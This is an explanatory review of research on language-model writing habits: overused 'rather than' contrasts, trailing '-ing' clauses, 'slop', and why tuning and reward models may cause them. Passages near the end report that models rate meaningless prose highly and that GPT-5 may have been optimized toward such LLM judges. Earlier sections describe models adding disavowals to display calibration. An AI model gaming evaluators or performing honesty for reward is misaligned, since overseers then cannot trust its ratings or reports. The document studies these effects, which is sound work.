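| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 1.06 | 1.02 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 1.03 | 1.20 |

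The 2019 abstracts are the fairer comparison, because a model may have helped write the 2026 ones. "Rather than" appeared about 0.1 times per 1,000 words in the 2019 abstracts. GPT-6 Sol used it 18 times as often, and the Claude models, which worked from a subset of the papers, used it 10 to 13 times as often. GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, used it no more often than people did.

The real 2026 papers use "rather than" at about the same rate as the Claude drafts. Many authors may have written with a model like Claude, but they may also have picked up the phrase from what they read. They seldom edit it out. In 793 preprints with more than one version, the rate was slightly higher in the latest version (0.988) than in the first (0.921).

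The habit also appears outside research papers. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), an industry count from the marketing company Graphite, compared 10,000 human articles from before ChatGPT with 90,000 articles that nine models wrote on the same topics. GPT-6 Astra used corrective phrases such as "rather than" and "not just" 12 times as often as people did. Zamaraeva and colleagues describe this category as also including "does not", which often doesn't mark a contrast, so the figure isn't comparable with the one for GPT-6 Sol.

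Druck also found that 65% of the overused phrases were specific to one model family. Claude Opus 5 used the pattern "less like a … and more like" about 105 times as often as people, and Gemini 3.1 Pro favoured formal transitions such as "furthermore". A taste that all human raters share can't explain these differences, so each developer's data or methods must matter too.

### Which uses annoyed readers

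Many uses of "rather than" are fine. For example, the team considers "we use the largest configuration rather than summing across all configurations" legitimate. It specifies which of two reasonable methods the writers chose. To separate uses like this from the irritating ones, two of the authors each labeled 1,000 occurrences. They saw the sentence and its neighbours but not the source, and marked a use as annoying if it annoyed them for any reason.

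Reader A found 4 of 248 uses from 2019 annoying (1.6%) and 75 of 652 from 2026 (11.5%). Reader B found none from 2019 annoying and 54 from 2026 (8.3%). The remaining 100 uses came from the 2026 papers that used the phrase most, and each reader found 12 of those annoying.

Of the 116 uses from the main 2026 sample that annoyed at least one reader, only 13 annoyed both. About six would have done so if the readers' choices had been unrelated, so their tastes overlapped, but not much. Carelessness doesn't explain the disagreement, because when the team showed them 80 of the items again, Reader A repeated the original label 76% of the time and Reader B 84%. Most of the uses that annoyed Reader B did not annoy Reader A, so Reader B was not simply more tolerant.

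Both readers expected the 2026 uses to annoy them more, and hiding the source can't have hidden the date completely, since a sentence about prompting a chatbot is unlikely to come from 2019. In a later exercise, they guessed whether a person or a language model had written various short passages. Between them they suspected only one of the 14 passages from 2019, but Reader A suspected 47% of those from 2026 and Reader B 27%. Their expectations may therefore have widened the gap between the two years. (They had also drafted parts of their own paper with Claude, and report deleting ten uses of "rather than" that it had introduced.)

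Suspecting AI writing and being annoyed by it were partly separate, though. Reader A's annoyance was unrelated to which papers they suspected, and Reader B's was only weakly related. Two other researchers, who had not judged annoyance, were more suspicious of passages with "rather than" than of passages without it, but they distinguished GPT-written passages from 2019 ones no better than chance.

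### Rare per use, common per paper

About nine in ten of the 2026 uses did not annoy Reader A, which sounds tolerable until one considers how many uses a paper contains. Suppose each use has a probability $p$ of annoying a given reader, independently of the other uses. A paper with $k$ uses then contains at least one annoying use with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

For Reader A, $p$ is 0.115, and the median 2026 paper has six uses. The chance that at least one of them annoys Reader A is $1 - 0.885^6$, or about 52%.

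The chance that a paper contains at least one annoying "rather than" depends on both how often authors use the phrase and what share of those uses are annoying. If authors used it six times per paper but only 1.6% of uses were annoying, as in 2019, the chance would be 9%. If they used it once per paper and 11.5% of uses were annoying, the chance would be 11.5%.

Zamaraeva and colleagues apply the formula to each paper's own count. They estimate that 51% of 2026 papers contain a use that annoys Reader A and 42% contain one that annoys Reader B. For 2019 papers, the estimate for Reader A is about 1%.

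The assumption of independence is doubtful for Reader B, whose annoying uses were concentrated in certain papers. Among those uses, 24 pairs shared a paper, compared with about six if the labels were shuffled. This bunching means that fewer papers are affected. For example, if half the papers had twice Reader B's average rate and the other half had no annoying uses, a paper with six uses would have a 33% chance of containing at least one annoying use, compared with 41% under independence. The 42% is therefore probably too high, but the general point still holds.

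It matters for training because preference data consist mostly of chat answers, which are far shorter than research papers. A labeler comparing two answers may see "rather than" only once, and if labelers react as these readers did, one use will usually not bother them.

### What the annoying uses have in common

The best-supported finding is that the wording in annoying uses tends to disparage the rejected option. For example, "meaningful signals rather than artifacts" makes the first option sound good and the second sound bad. GPT-6 Sol rated how favourably the author presented each option, on a scale from −2 to +2, without seeing the readers' labels. In the uses that annoyed Reader A, the preferred option scored 2.21 points higher than the rejected one, compared with 0.86 in the uses Reader A found legitimate. For Reader B, the gaps were 1.62 and 0.94.

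The team recorded this prediction before running the test, and the result held when Claude rated a sample of the uses again. Uses that favour the rejected option are seldom annoying, and they account for part of the difference. For example, an author might admit that an experiment is a quick check "rather than a complete simulation of deployment". When the team left such uses out, the difference shrank but remained.

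Disparagement doesn't fully explain Reader A's annoyance. In a later set of uses, mostly from papers written by models, the gap was 1.42 for the uses that annoyed Reader A and 1.18 for the others, a difference that could be chance. The models also differ in how much they disparage the rejected side. The average gap was 0.87 in the 2019 papers, 1.06 in the 2026 papers and 1.73 in papers by GPT-6 Sol, while the Claude models were no more disparaging than the original papers.

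In some annoying uses, the rejected option is a straw man, which the team defines as an option that no competent author in the field would adopt or defend. An example is "this is counted rather than assumed". Such an option would usually fail the live-alternative test that Peng and colleagues applied to Chinese contrasts. On average, two coders who had not judged annoyance saw a straw man in 34% of the uses that annoyed Reader A and in 18% of the legitimate ones. For Reader B the figures were 55% and 19%, but the 55% is based on only ten uses.

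This evidence is weaker because the idea came from reading the labeled uses, and the four coders who looked for straw men in the same 151 sentences found from 7 to 42. The instructions may also have primed the readers by illustrating "annoying" with an invented sentence about preferring "accurate, reliable results" to "inaccurate, unreliable ones".

In the remaining type, which the paper calls a disavowal, the author declines a stronger claim about their own work, often one nobody had made, as in "a hypothesis rather than a tested mechanism". Among 398 uses from human and GPT papers, 52% of disavowals annoyed Reader A, compared with 9% of other uses. For Reader B the figures were 21% and 5%. Reader B's reaction in the original sample was weaker and could be chance. The team also defined the category only after reading annotated uses, so it needs a test on new readers.

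None of the 2019 uses in that set were disavowals, but 28% of GPT-5.6 Sol's were. The share also rose when models revised their drafts, from 6% of sampled uses to 26% for GPT-6 Sol and from 11% to 23% for Claude. This is probably because the reviewer had complained about overclaiming. Disavowing the stronger claim makes sense as a reply to the reviewer, who has just raised it, but the reader of the revised paper hasn't seen the review, so the disavowal seems unprompted.

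Revision also made Claude's uses of "rather than" more annoying to Reader A, the only reader who labeled them. Reader A found 10% of the uses annoying in first drafts and 23% in revisions. Zamaraeva and colleagues attribute this increase mostly to disavowals, but controlling for disavowals reduced the estimated effect of revision by only about a third (from 0.91 to 0.58 in log-odds). With 160 uses, the remaining effect was no longer distinguishable from chance, but this doesn't show that it was zero.

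### What raters and reward models prefer

There is already some evidence that models develop wording habits in research prose after pretraining. Juzek, Ming and Hernandez (2026), in *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts*, had base and tuned versions of six open models continue medical abstracts, then compared the results with the human-written originals. They identified overused words such as "additionally" and "strategy" and linked part of the overuse to preference tuning. But the tuned models had also been through SFT, so comparing them with the base models can't separate the effects of the two stages.

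Zamaraeva and colleagues looked directly for a preference in four public datasets. One is *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), in which GPT-4 scored four answers to each of about 64,000 instructions. The table shows how much a phrase changed the odds that judges chose an answer, after adjusting for length.

| | UltraFeedback | Tülu 3 | HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | People | People |
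| Pairs | 61,000 | 270,000 | 7,000 | 22,000 |
| "rather than" | 0.99 | 1.09 | 1.37 | 1.24 |
| "instead of" | 0.92 | 0.90 | 1.23 | 1.31 |
| "X, not Y" | 1.24 | 0.90 | 1.14 | 1.35 |
| "not only X but Y" | 1.39 | 1.14 | 1.41 | 1.13 |

People favoured "rather than" more clearly than the LLM judges did. An odds ratio of 1.24 means that, of two otherwise equal answers, people would choose the one with the phrase about 55% of the time.

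This preference is slight, but with $\beta$ at 0.1, as in the earlier examples, tuning would multiply the odds of the phrase by $1.24^{10}$, or about 8.6. A preference this small could therefore produce a sevenfold rise, although that value of $\beta$ is only an illustration.

The analysis doesn't establish that the phrase itself caused the preference, because it adjusts only for length, and better answers may contain more comparisons of every kind. The human raters also favoured "instead of" about as strongly as "rather than", so if preferences like theirs were driving the change in research papers, both phrases should have become more common. But "rather than" rose sharply while "instead of" became rarer.

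A test with minimal pairs avoids comparing different answers. The team took 424 sentences from the annotated papers and scored three versions of each with four open reward models. In an invented example, the original is "We report the median rather than the mean." The second version deletes the clause, leaving "We report the median." The third replaces it with a clause of about the same length that makes no contrast, such as "We report the median for all five datasets." Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the replacements. The table shows how much each kind of clause added to the average score of the sentence without it.

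| Reward model | "Rather than" clause | Replacement clause | Replacement's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.88 | 0.62 | 70% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.83 | 0.54 | 65% |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.54 | 0.91 | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.46 | 1.33 | 54% |

Without the replacement clauses, the experiment would have made the preference for "rather than" look two or three times as large as it is, because more than half of the gain comes from having more text in that position.

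Each model still preferred the original to the replacement in about 70% of sentences. That could be a preference for contrast, or the original may fit better because the author wrote it to say something about the paper, while Claude wrote the replacement to fill a gap. In sentences from 2019, where more of the contrasts were legitimate, only two of the four models clearly preferred the original.

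All four reward models belong to the Skywork family and share a training pipeline, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four unrelated models would be.

The reward models didn't penalize the annoying uses. With length held fixed, three of the four gave a larger bonus to clauses that annoyed Reader A than to clauses Reader A found legitimate. This comparison included only 40 annoying clauses, and the difference didn't appear with Reader B's labels. Still, the result fits Peng and colleagues' finding that reward models barely distinguish needed contrasts from unneeded ones.

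### Honesty as an explanation

The UltraFeedback data also contain a randomized experiment. Before a model answered, Cui and colleagues added a randomly chosen principle to its instructions, such as helpfulness or honesty. By honesty they meant that a model should know what it doesn't know and express uncertainty, and in one of the honesty prompts they explicitly requested "weakeners", such as "perhaps". Because the assignment was random, a difference in wording between answers given different principles is an effect of the instruction.

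Telling models to be honest instead of helpful raised the odds of "rather than" by a factor of 1.15 and of "not X but Y" by a factor of 1.34. It lowered the odds of "not only X but Y", which amplifies a claim, by a factor of 0.68. This is the firmest causal result in the paper, but the effect on "rather than" is small. If 10% of helpful answers contained the phrase, about 11.3% of honest ones would. The models dated from 2023 or earlier, and the experiment changed only their instructions, so it doesn't show what happens when developers train a model to be honest.

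Zamaraeva and colleagues conjecture that "rather than" is an easy way to display calibration, meaning confidence that matches the evidence. A model that names an overstatement and rejects it seems careful, and a judge who reads a single answer may give it credit. Over a whole paper, the repetition becomes tiresome. The conjecture would explain the effect of the honesty instruction and the disavowals that models add when they revise.

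Displayed calibration probably doesn't explain most of the rise, though. Disavowals, its plainest case, made up only about 11% of the 2026 uses that the team coded and none of the coded 2019 uses, so they account for roughly an eighth of the increase. Most of the new uses contrast methods or findings, which may serve other purposes.

Two of the paper's own results also fit the conjecture poorly. The judges for UltraFeedback and Tülu 3 had to rate honesty, yet those datasets show little or no preference for "rather than". In the UltraFeedback experiment, a separate instruction to state an explicit level of confidence was associated with lower odds of the phrase (0.85). A defender could reply that a subtler signal is unnecessary once a model has stated its confidence.

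Reward models also seem to penalize expressions of uncertainty. *One Bias After Another* tested five reward models, including three of the four Skywork models from the "rather than" experiment. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". When a correct answer began this way, the models' accuracy at scoring it above wrong answers fell by an average of 22.6%. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which reward models gave hedged statements negative scores.

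If these reward models rewarded calibration in general, they should not penalize a plain admission of doubt. But a narrower version of the conjecture could still be right. "A hypothesis rather than a tested mechanism" states a limitation confidently, without a "perhaps" or an "I think". A model trained to seem both honest and confident might learn to write this kind of sentence. A simple test would be to score the same limitation written as a disavowal and as an open hedge, but the team's minimal pairs did not include this comparison.

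A rival explanation involves a different stage of training. The Cybernetic Forests essay *It's Not Just X. It's Y* suggests that the related "It's not X, it's Y" comes from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Someone working out a date might say "It wasn't Thursday, it was Wednesday", and if such phrasing leads a model to correct solutions, training will make it more common. The essay gives no measurements. The most direct evidence so far is discouraging for both explanations. Zamaraeva and colleagues ran a small test on Tülu 3, an open model with a public checkpoint from each stage, and found that "rather than" was no more common after preference tuning and training on checkable answers than after SFT.

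## Trailing "-ing" clauses and what tuning adds to a base model

The Tülu 3 test is small, and researchers have compared base and tuned models on a much larger scale for another habit, the trailing clause. Here are two invented sentences that end in one:

- "The bridge closed in March, adding forty minutes to the bus ride."
- "The bridge closed in March, underscoring its importance to the town."

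One way to check a trailing "-ing" clause is to turn it into its own sentence and ask how the writer could know it. A passenger could check "The closure added forty minutes to the bus ride" against the old timetable. "The closure underscored the bridge's importance to the town" needs support, because towns also close bridges that hardly anyone uses. If an earlier sentence had said that ambulances could no longer reach the hospital, the claim would follow, but the reader would hardly need it.

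Trailing "-ing" clauses make unsupported claims easy to write. The clause has no subject of its own and needs no connecting word, so a writer can say "The bridge closed in March, underscoring its importance to the town" without specifying what underscores the importance, or how. Readers notice the leap when much the same claim is written as "The bridge closed in March, so it is important to the town."

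### How often models write them

For *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2025) took two consecutive chunks of about 500 words from each of 12,000 English texts, including news, fiction and academic articles. They had six models read the first chunk and write the next 500 words, then compared each continuation with the human author's second chunk. This keeps topic and genre nearly constant. They repeated the exercise with a second collection of the same size.

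A program counted 66 grammatical features in every text, including present participial clauses, the broader type to which trailing "-ing" clauses belong. The four tuned models used these clauses at roughly 2 to 5 times the human rate, with GPT-4o the highest at 5.3 times. The two base models, Llama 3 8B and 70B, stayed close to the human rate. The tuned models also used 1.5 to 2 times as many nominalizations, which are nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development".

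Larger models were no closer to people in their grammar. A classifier used the grammatical counts to identify the writer of each text as either a person or a specific one of the six models. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. Most of its mistakes confused two sizes of the same kind of model, such as the tuned 8B and 70B versions of Llama. Tuning changed the grammar far more than making a model almost nine times larger did.

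The base models used trailing "-ing" clauses at a human-like rate but could still write badly. One Llama base text repeated the name Deborah 308 times. The prompts also differed, since the tuned models were told to match the style of the text while the base models just continued it. That instruction should have helped the tuned models match human usage, so it probably doesn't explain their higher rates.

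Other studies broadly agree. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that models tended to write more present participial clauses than people did in every kind of text it tested, except for Qwen models writing fiction. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) compared many models with people on broader measures of English style, and a Llama 3.1 base model came closest to the human texts.

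None of these counts shows that the clauses are non sequiturs. Reinhart and colleagues illustrate the pattern with a GPT-4o sentence about a wrestling match: "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." Only the second of its two participial clauses trails. Both describe what Bryan is doing without adding a claim about its significance.

The frequency still matters, as it did for "rather than". If the same share of trailing clauses is loose for both, a model that writes them five times as often as a person also writes five times as many loose ones. Nobody has yet sorted trailing clauses by whether they follow from the sentence, as Peng and colleagues did for Chinese contrasts, so the share could differ between models and people.

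### What editors mark as faulty

Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) studied readers' objections directly in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*. "Slop" is a popular word for low-quality text that seems machine-made. The team asked 19 experts in writing, linguistics and related fields to define it, and turned their answers into seven kinds of fault: low information density, irrelevance, factual error, bias, poor structure (repetition or reliance on templates), incoherence and unsuitable tone. Three professional copy-editors then highlighted these faults in news articles and short answers to search queries. Some of the articles were written by people, and the editors found faults in some of those too.

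All seven kinds of fault made an editor more likely to call the whole text slop, and irrelevance had the largest effect. All three editors marked one passage as irrelevant, though it is easy to follow. It covers surgeons' treatment of Roman gladiators and then the spread of surgical techniques in the Renaissance. Incoherence and tone predicted the verdict on news articles, while factual errors and poor structure were the strongest predictors for the short answers.

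The scheme has no category for trailing clauses. An editor could file "underscoring its importance to the town" under density, relevance, coherence or tone, so the study can't show how many of the faults were trailing clauses. It also defines incoherence as poor sentence structure or organization, which is broader than a missing link between neighbouring clauses.

The editors agreed more on which passages were bad than on whether a whole text was slop. For each pair of editors, between 64% and 80% of the highlighted passages overlapped, though this figure isn't corrected for chance and the editors highlighted long passages. Their agreement on whole texts was little better than chance.

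GPT-5 did much worse at finding the passages. When Shaib and colleagues asked it to look for one kind of fault at a time in the news articles, it flagged faults in about as many articles as the editors did, but usually in different places. For irrelevance, its highlights covered only 2% of the text that editors marked. When given the full guide and asked for an overall verdict, it called 8% of the texts slop, compared with 34% for the editors. Some of the mismatch comes from the editors disagreeing with each other, but a developer who used GPT-5 as the judge in preference tuning would still get little of these editors' criticism into the reward.

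### Which stage of tuning adds a habit

Reinhart and colleagues compared base models with finished ones, and Meta's finished models had been through both SFT and preference tuning. Their result shows that tuning raises the rate of participial clauses, but not which stage causes the increase.

Work on single words has the same difficulty. Boggia reports that Juzek and Ward investigated why models overuse words such as "delve" and "intricate". They found no evidence that the model architecture, the method of choosing words or the raw training data was responsible. Their comparisons between models were consistent with a role for human feedback, but they left the cause open. Juzek, Ming and Hernandez later found that tuned models favour words of Romance origin more than base models do, according to Reinhart's summary in the reading list *llm style*. They suggest that such words sound formal and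 prestigious. If tuning pushes a model toward formal prose in general, it could also increase participial clauses and nominalizations, even if no rater ever noticed a trailing clause.

Tuning can also remove a habit. In *The Last Fingerprint* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B wrote ten essays before tuning and ten after. The base model used four em dashes in 8,186 words, and the tuned model used none in 9,241. With so few em dashes, the difference could be chance. If both models used them at the same rate, all four would fall in the base model's essays about 5% of the time.

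To separate the stages of training, researchers need checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved along the way. Two of the studies of contrasts used checkpoints, and their results seem to conflict.

| | Peng and colleagues | Zamaraeva and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase | "Not X, but Y" in Chinese | "Rather than" in English |
| Task | Answers to 1,061 prompts | Research papers from 91 abstracts |
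| Open models | 12 checkpoints, five families | Three checkpoints of Tülu 3 8B |
| From base to SFT | Rose in all five families | Not tested |
| From SFT to DPO | Rose in both families tested | No consistent change |
| After training on checkable answers | Not tested | No consistent change |
| Recent commercial models | 2.5 to 9.2 times the human rate | 10 to 18 times the human rate |

Peng and colleagues made seven comparisons between consecutive training stages, and the construction became more frequent in all of them. If each change were equally likely to go either way, the chance of seven rises would be 1 in 128. But the counts included answers that the length limit had cut off. Without those answers, the construction becomes less frequent from base to SFT in the OLMo 2 family, and the chance of six or more rises out of seven is about 1 in 16. In another family, MiMo, much of the construction's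 density came from a few answers that repeated it.

The increases are also tiny. The second largest, for Tülu 3 between SFT and DPO, was 0.154 uses per 10,000 characters, or one more use in every 65,000 characters. The commercial models' rates ranged from 1.1 to 3.1 on the same measure. Ten of the twelve open checkpoints used the construction at roughly half the human rate or less.

Tülu 3 appears in both studies, so a difference between models can't explain the conflict at the DPO stage. These are its rates of "rather than" per 1,000 words in first drafts, with the number of papers that contained the phrase:

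| | 45 abstracts from 2019 | 46 abstracts from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Original human-signed papers | 0.07 (9 papers) | 1.11 (44 papers) |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | 0.04 (3 papers) | 0.44 (11 papers) |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | 0.09 (6 papers) | 0.22 (12 papers) |
| Tülu 3, final model | 0.04 (3 papers) | 0.21 (13 papers) |

Between SFT and DPO, the rate doubled for one set of abstracts and halved for the other. With so few uses, both changes could be chance. A study would need roughly 300 papers from each stage to have an 80% chance of detecting a real increase from 3 papers in 45 to 6 in 45. A rise as small as those in Chinese could easily go unnoticed here.

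Language could also matter because Peng and colleagues counted phrases at each stage per 10,000 characters, including English ones. If a base model sometimes answers Chinese prompts in English and tuning makes it stay in Chinese, a Chinese phrase will become more frequent even if the model uses contrasts no more often when it writes Chinese. The tasks also differ, since a chat prompt can contain a question for the model to correct, while the paper-writing prompt gave Tülu 3 only a title and an abstract. "Rather than" usually compares two options inside a sentence, while "not X, but Y" often states the main point, so one could become more common without the other.

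In both studies, high rates occurred mainly in commercial models. The cause could be the developers' private data, but it could also be the models' size or age. The open checkpoints all had about 7 or 8 billion parameters, and Tülu 3 dates from 2024. GPT-4o, a commercial model from the same year, didn't overuse "rather than". So neither commercial training nor a larger model is enough to produce that habit, and something that changed later probably matters. But GPT-4o had the highest rate of participial clauses in Reinhart and colleagues' study, which suggests that the two habits have at least partly different causes.

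### Rival explanations of the contrast habit

Developers may not know the cause either. Oremus (2026) asked several of them for *The Most Famous AI Writing Tic Is Also the Most Mysterious*, a July article in The Atlantic. Laurentia Romaniuk, a product manager for model behavior at OpenAI, called the habit "contrastive phrasing" and acknowledged that ChatGPT overuses it. She said that the company was working to broaden the chatbot's repertoire and that users could meanwhile try custom instructions. Anthropic and Google didn't respond to interview requests. OpenAI has traced at least one other habit, its models' mentions of goblins, to a specific reward, but it hasn't offered a similar explanation for contrasts.

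Boggia begins with promotional prose. The web contains a lot of advertising copy and motivational writing, where phrases like "This is not a course. It is a journey" are common. In Il Post's *Perché i chatbot sono fissati con* (2026), the linguist Beatrice Cristalli attributes the popularity of such phrases online to their surprise and emotional effect. But base models learn from the web too, and the open base models used the Chinese construction less than their tuned versions did. Boggia's counts also don't fit well with a simple spillover from advertising, because the Claude models used the figure 26 times per 10,000 words in promotional texts but only 1.3 times in informal answers. The models seem to have learned where the figure belongs as well as how to write it.

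A weaker version of this explanation is still plausible, in which pretraining may supply the phrase and tuning may then push the model toward the kind of writing that contains it. Something similar seems to happen in fiction. According to Reinhart's reading list, Hamilton and Mimno generated 20,000 stories with four models, and nearly 90% included stock elements such as a character called Elias or a lighthouse. These elements were rare in the training data of the one model whose data are public. Hamilton and Mimno suggest that tuning steers models away from the copyrighted characters and adult content found in most of the training stories, which makes the small fraction of other stories far more likely.

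Another possibility is that models learn the habit from each other. Elyas Masrour, an engineer at the AI-detection company Pangram, told Oremus that habits are hard to remove because developers train new models on text from older ones. This would explain why several developers' models share the habit, and it predicts a rise at SFT, when a model imitates examples. It would also explain why Tülu 3 lacks "rather than", since it could only learn from models of GPT-4o's generation or earlier. It can't explain how the first model acquired the habit.

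Rater preference could explain why models overuse contrasts. Tuhin Chakrabarty, a computer scientist at Stony Brook University and one of Shaib's co-authors, told Oremus that reviewers plausibly gave contrasts high marks, because a model that moves from a poor description to a better one seems to be reasoning. Boggia's argument for this explanation relies on Juzek and Ward's work on single words. The direct evidence is mixed. Human raters slightly favoured some contrasts in the English preference data, and several reward models favoured them in edited pairs, but the Chinese preference data showed no clear effect. The calculations with $\beta$ showed that a slight preference can be enough, so this explanation needs the fewest additional assumptions. However, it doesn't easily explain why GPT-4o, which had been through preference tuning, didn't overuse "rather than". Perhaps raters' tastes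 or instructions changed after 2024, or developers began to optimize harder for the same tastes.

The timing better fits Salvaggio's explanation in the Cybernetic Forests essay, which is that the habit comes from training on problems with checkable answers. Such problems became a much larger part of commercial training after GPT-4o. The habit would have to spread from solving problems to writing prose, and nobody has shown that it does. Tülu 3's rate of "rather than" didn't rise at this stage, though its training on checkable answers was modest by later standards. The essay also predicts that the same training should encourage words such as "suppose", "alternatively" and "wait", which would be easy to test.

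The remaining explanation is that a model generates text one token at a time and can't go back. After "This is", it could choose from many descriptions, each fairly unlikely, or it could write "not". The experts Oremus consulted suggest that "not just" is the safer choice, because it lets the model give an obvious description first and put off the cleverer one.

A calculation shows how this could work. Suppose "not" has a 10% chance of coming next, and 45 descriptions have a 2% chance each. Developers can make a model favour likely tokens by lowering a setting called the temperature, $T$, which changes each probability $p$ in proportion to $p^{1/T}$. With $T$ at 0.5, the chance of "not" becomes

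$$\frac{0.10^2}{0.10^2 + 45 \times 0.02^2} = \frac{0.010}{0.028} \approx 36\%$$

As $T$ approaches zero, the chance approaches 100%, even though the model originally gave the descriptions a combined chance of 90%.

In *Metannoying*, Robbins proposes a different mechanism. Language models represent a word by the words that tend to appear near it, and opposites such as "hot" and "cold" appear near almost the same words. On this view, a model can't work out an opposition internally, so it writes out both terms. Robbins concedes in a footnote that newer research finds signs of such oppositions inside models. The mechanism also doesn't explain why a model would introduce an opposition that wasn't already in the context.

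Boggia replies that a well-trained model usually produces the word it needs at the first attempt, so word-by-word generation doesn't force it to correct itself. It only stops the model from going back to delete an empty contrast, as a human writer could. A comparison with base models supports this reply. They also generate text word by word, and Peng and colleagues ran every open checkpoint at a temperature of 0.1 on about two-thirds of the prompts, yet most of the checkpoints used the construction less than people do. Word-by-word generation may amplify a habit that training created, but it can't be the whole cause.

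### An experiment that could decide

Peng and colleagues outline a controlled retraining experiment for the preference stage. Researchers would preference-tune several copies of one SFT model with the same prompts, mix of sources and number of updates, varying only the preference pairs that contain a contrast. In one version, for example, they could rewrite every "not X, but Y" in a winning answer as a plain "Y". In a control version, they could shorten some other sentence by the same amount, in case the editing itself has an effect. They would repeat each run with different random seeds, because a habit can appear in a single run by chance. They would then measure how many answers contain a contrast, how often it recurs within an answer, and whether the context warrants it.

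The same approach could test the other explanations if researchers changed one stage at a time:

| Explanation | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Promotional prose | Remove such text before pretraining | Fewer contrasts after identical tuning |
| Imitation of other models | Use human-written answers for SFT | Fewer contrasts already after SFT |
| Rater preference | Edit contrasts in the preference pairs | Fewer contrasts only after preference tuning |
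| Checkable answers | Leave out that stage | Fewer contrasts only in the final model |
| Word-by-word generation | Make each of these changes in turn | About as many contrasts every time |

More than one row could be right, since SFT might introduce a phrase that preference tuning then amplifies. Acting on the pretraining row would cost by far the most. Editing the existing preference data would have very little effect on the Chinese construction, because only 86 winning answers in the Tülu 3 collection contain it. Researchers would have to add pairs, as Zhang and colleagues did when they used about 100 pairs to give a reward model a preference for lists.

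The experiment also needs to start with a training recipe that produces the overuse. Tülu 3 doesn't overuse the phrase, so there is no overuse to eliminate by removing a cause from its training. Zamaraeva and colleagues therefore call for tests on a model that overuses the phrase and has a known training history, which currently excludes the commercial models that overuse it most.

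## Literary nonsense that language models rate highly

Empty metaphors are harder to count than contrasts or trailing clauses because no fixed words mark them. The bread example contained one, "the quiet grammar of the crumb". In fiction, such phrases are also harder to object to, because readers expect figurative language and a writer may want to leave an image open to interpretation.

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it promised "compelling, resonant writing with literary depth and rhythm" (Fortune, 2025). That month, Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, examined the model's fiction and found striking images that made no sense when he tried to work them out. Anthropic's Claude reportedly still rated the prose as literature. Heilig hypothesized that OpenAI had optimized GPT-5 to get high ratings from other language models, which would explain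 why a model rates such prose highly even though it confuses human readers.

### A street scene with the sense removed

Heilig then tested whether OpenAI's models have this taste. *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, a March 2026 AFP report in The Star, describes the experiment. He started with a plainly written text in which a man walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera. He wrote increasingly far-fetched variations of it, adding words from categories such as references to the body, film noir atmosphere and technical jargon, and asked the models to rate them out of 10 for literary quality. He repeated the tests many times on models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, then the newest.

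The most extreme versions no longer mention the man, the street or the camera. GPT gave a high rating to one that begins "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash" and goes on to an "eschaton pooling in existential void".

Götterdämmerung, the twilight of the gods, is the last opera of Wagner's *Ring*. A corpus can be a body or a collection of texts, and a body can bleed. But a cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file, so nothing can bleed through it. A determined reader could argue that the body is lost for good, because nobody can reconstruct a file from its hash, or that the body has been identified, because a hash works as a file's fingerprint. The rest of the text supports neither of these nearly opposite readings. The eschaton, meaning the end of the world, does at least "pool" as blood would, but the next fragment, "Photons whispering prayers",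 lacks even that link.

The models gave nonsense higher ratings even with their reasoning features switched on, so answering without first working through the problem can't be the whole explanation. Peng and colleagues saw something similar when Claude identified a contrast in Chinese text as logically odd but still preferred to keep it.

How bad a high rating is depends on what the model compares the nonsense with. The starting text is deliberately flat, so it deserves a low mark for literary quality, and almost any imagery might seem an improvement. AFP's report doesn't give the scores, which leaves the size of the gap unclear. A stricter comparison would use a sentence that has both imagery and sense, and a second version with the nouns moved around. Here is an invented pair:

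- "Rain ran down the lens of the surveillance camera, and the man wiped his own eyes."
- "Eyes ran down the man of the surveillance camera, and the rain wiped his own lens."

Both versions have the same words, length and grammar, so a judge that scored them equally would be ignoring their meaning. Stiennon and colleagues applied the same principle when they shuffled the order of sentences, but they left each sentence intact.

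Heilig's results with arguments are harder to excuse as leniency toward art. When he added nonsense to an argument, GPT's evaluation of the whole could become more or less favourable. It is reasonable to rate an argument lower for containing a meaningless sentence, but not higher, since the sentence doesn't support the conclusion. Because the effect went in both directions, the results also show that nonsense doesn't always raise GPT's rating.

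Henry Shevlin, associate director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, who was not involved in the research, told AFP that the effect leaves processes with little human oversight "ripe for exploitation", citing academic journals that use language models to review submissions. Heilig, whose worry is broader, expects that agents which act independently and have aesthetic preferences will often seem irrational to people.

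After Heilig published a similar experiment in August 2025, he noticed that GPT had begun to call some of his phrases a "literary experiment". He took this as a sign that someone at OpenAI had modified the chatbot to recognize them, but the model could also have picked them up from online discussion of his work. Recognizing a few phrases doesn't make a model better at judging prose. Heilig also kept changing the words, so his later results don't depend on the phrases he had already published. Those results stop at GPT-5.4, so they don't cover the GPT-6 models in the studies of contrasts.

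### Did such ratings produce the prose?

The experiment shows that several finished GPT models rate nonsense highly. Heilig's hypothesis about how GPT-5 learned to write goes further. It requires that OpenAI used a language model to judge fiction during training, that this earlier model also rated nonsense highly, and that its scores influenced training enough to change GPT-5's prose. OpenAI hasn't released the details of that training.

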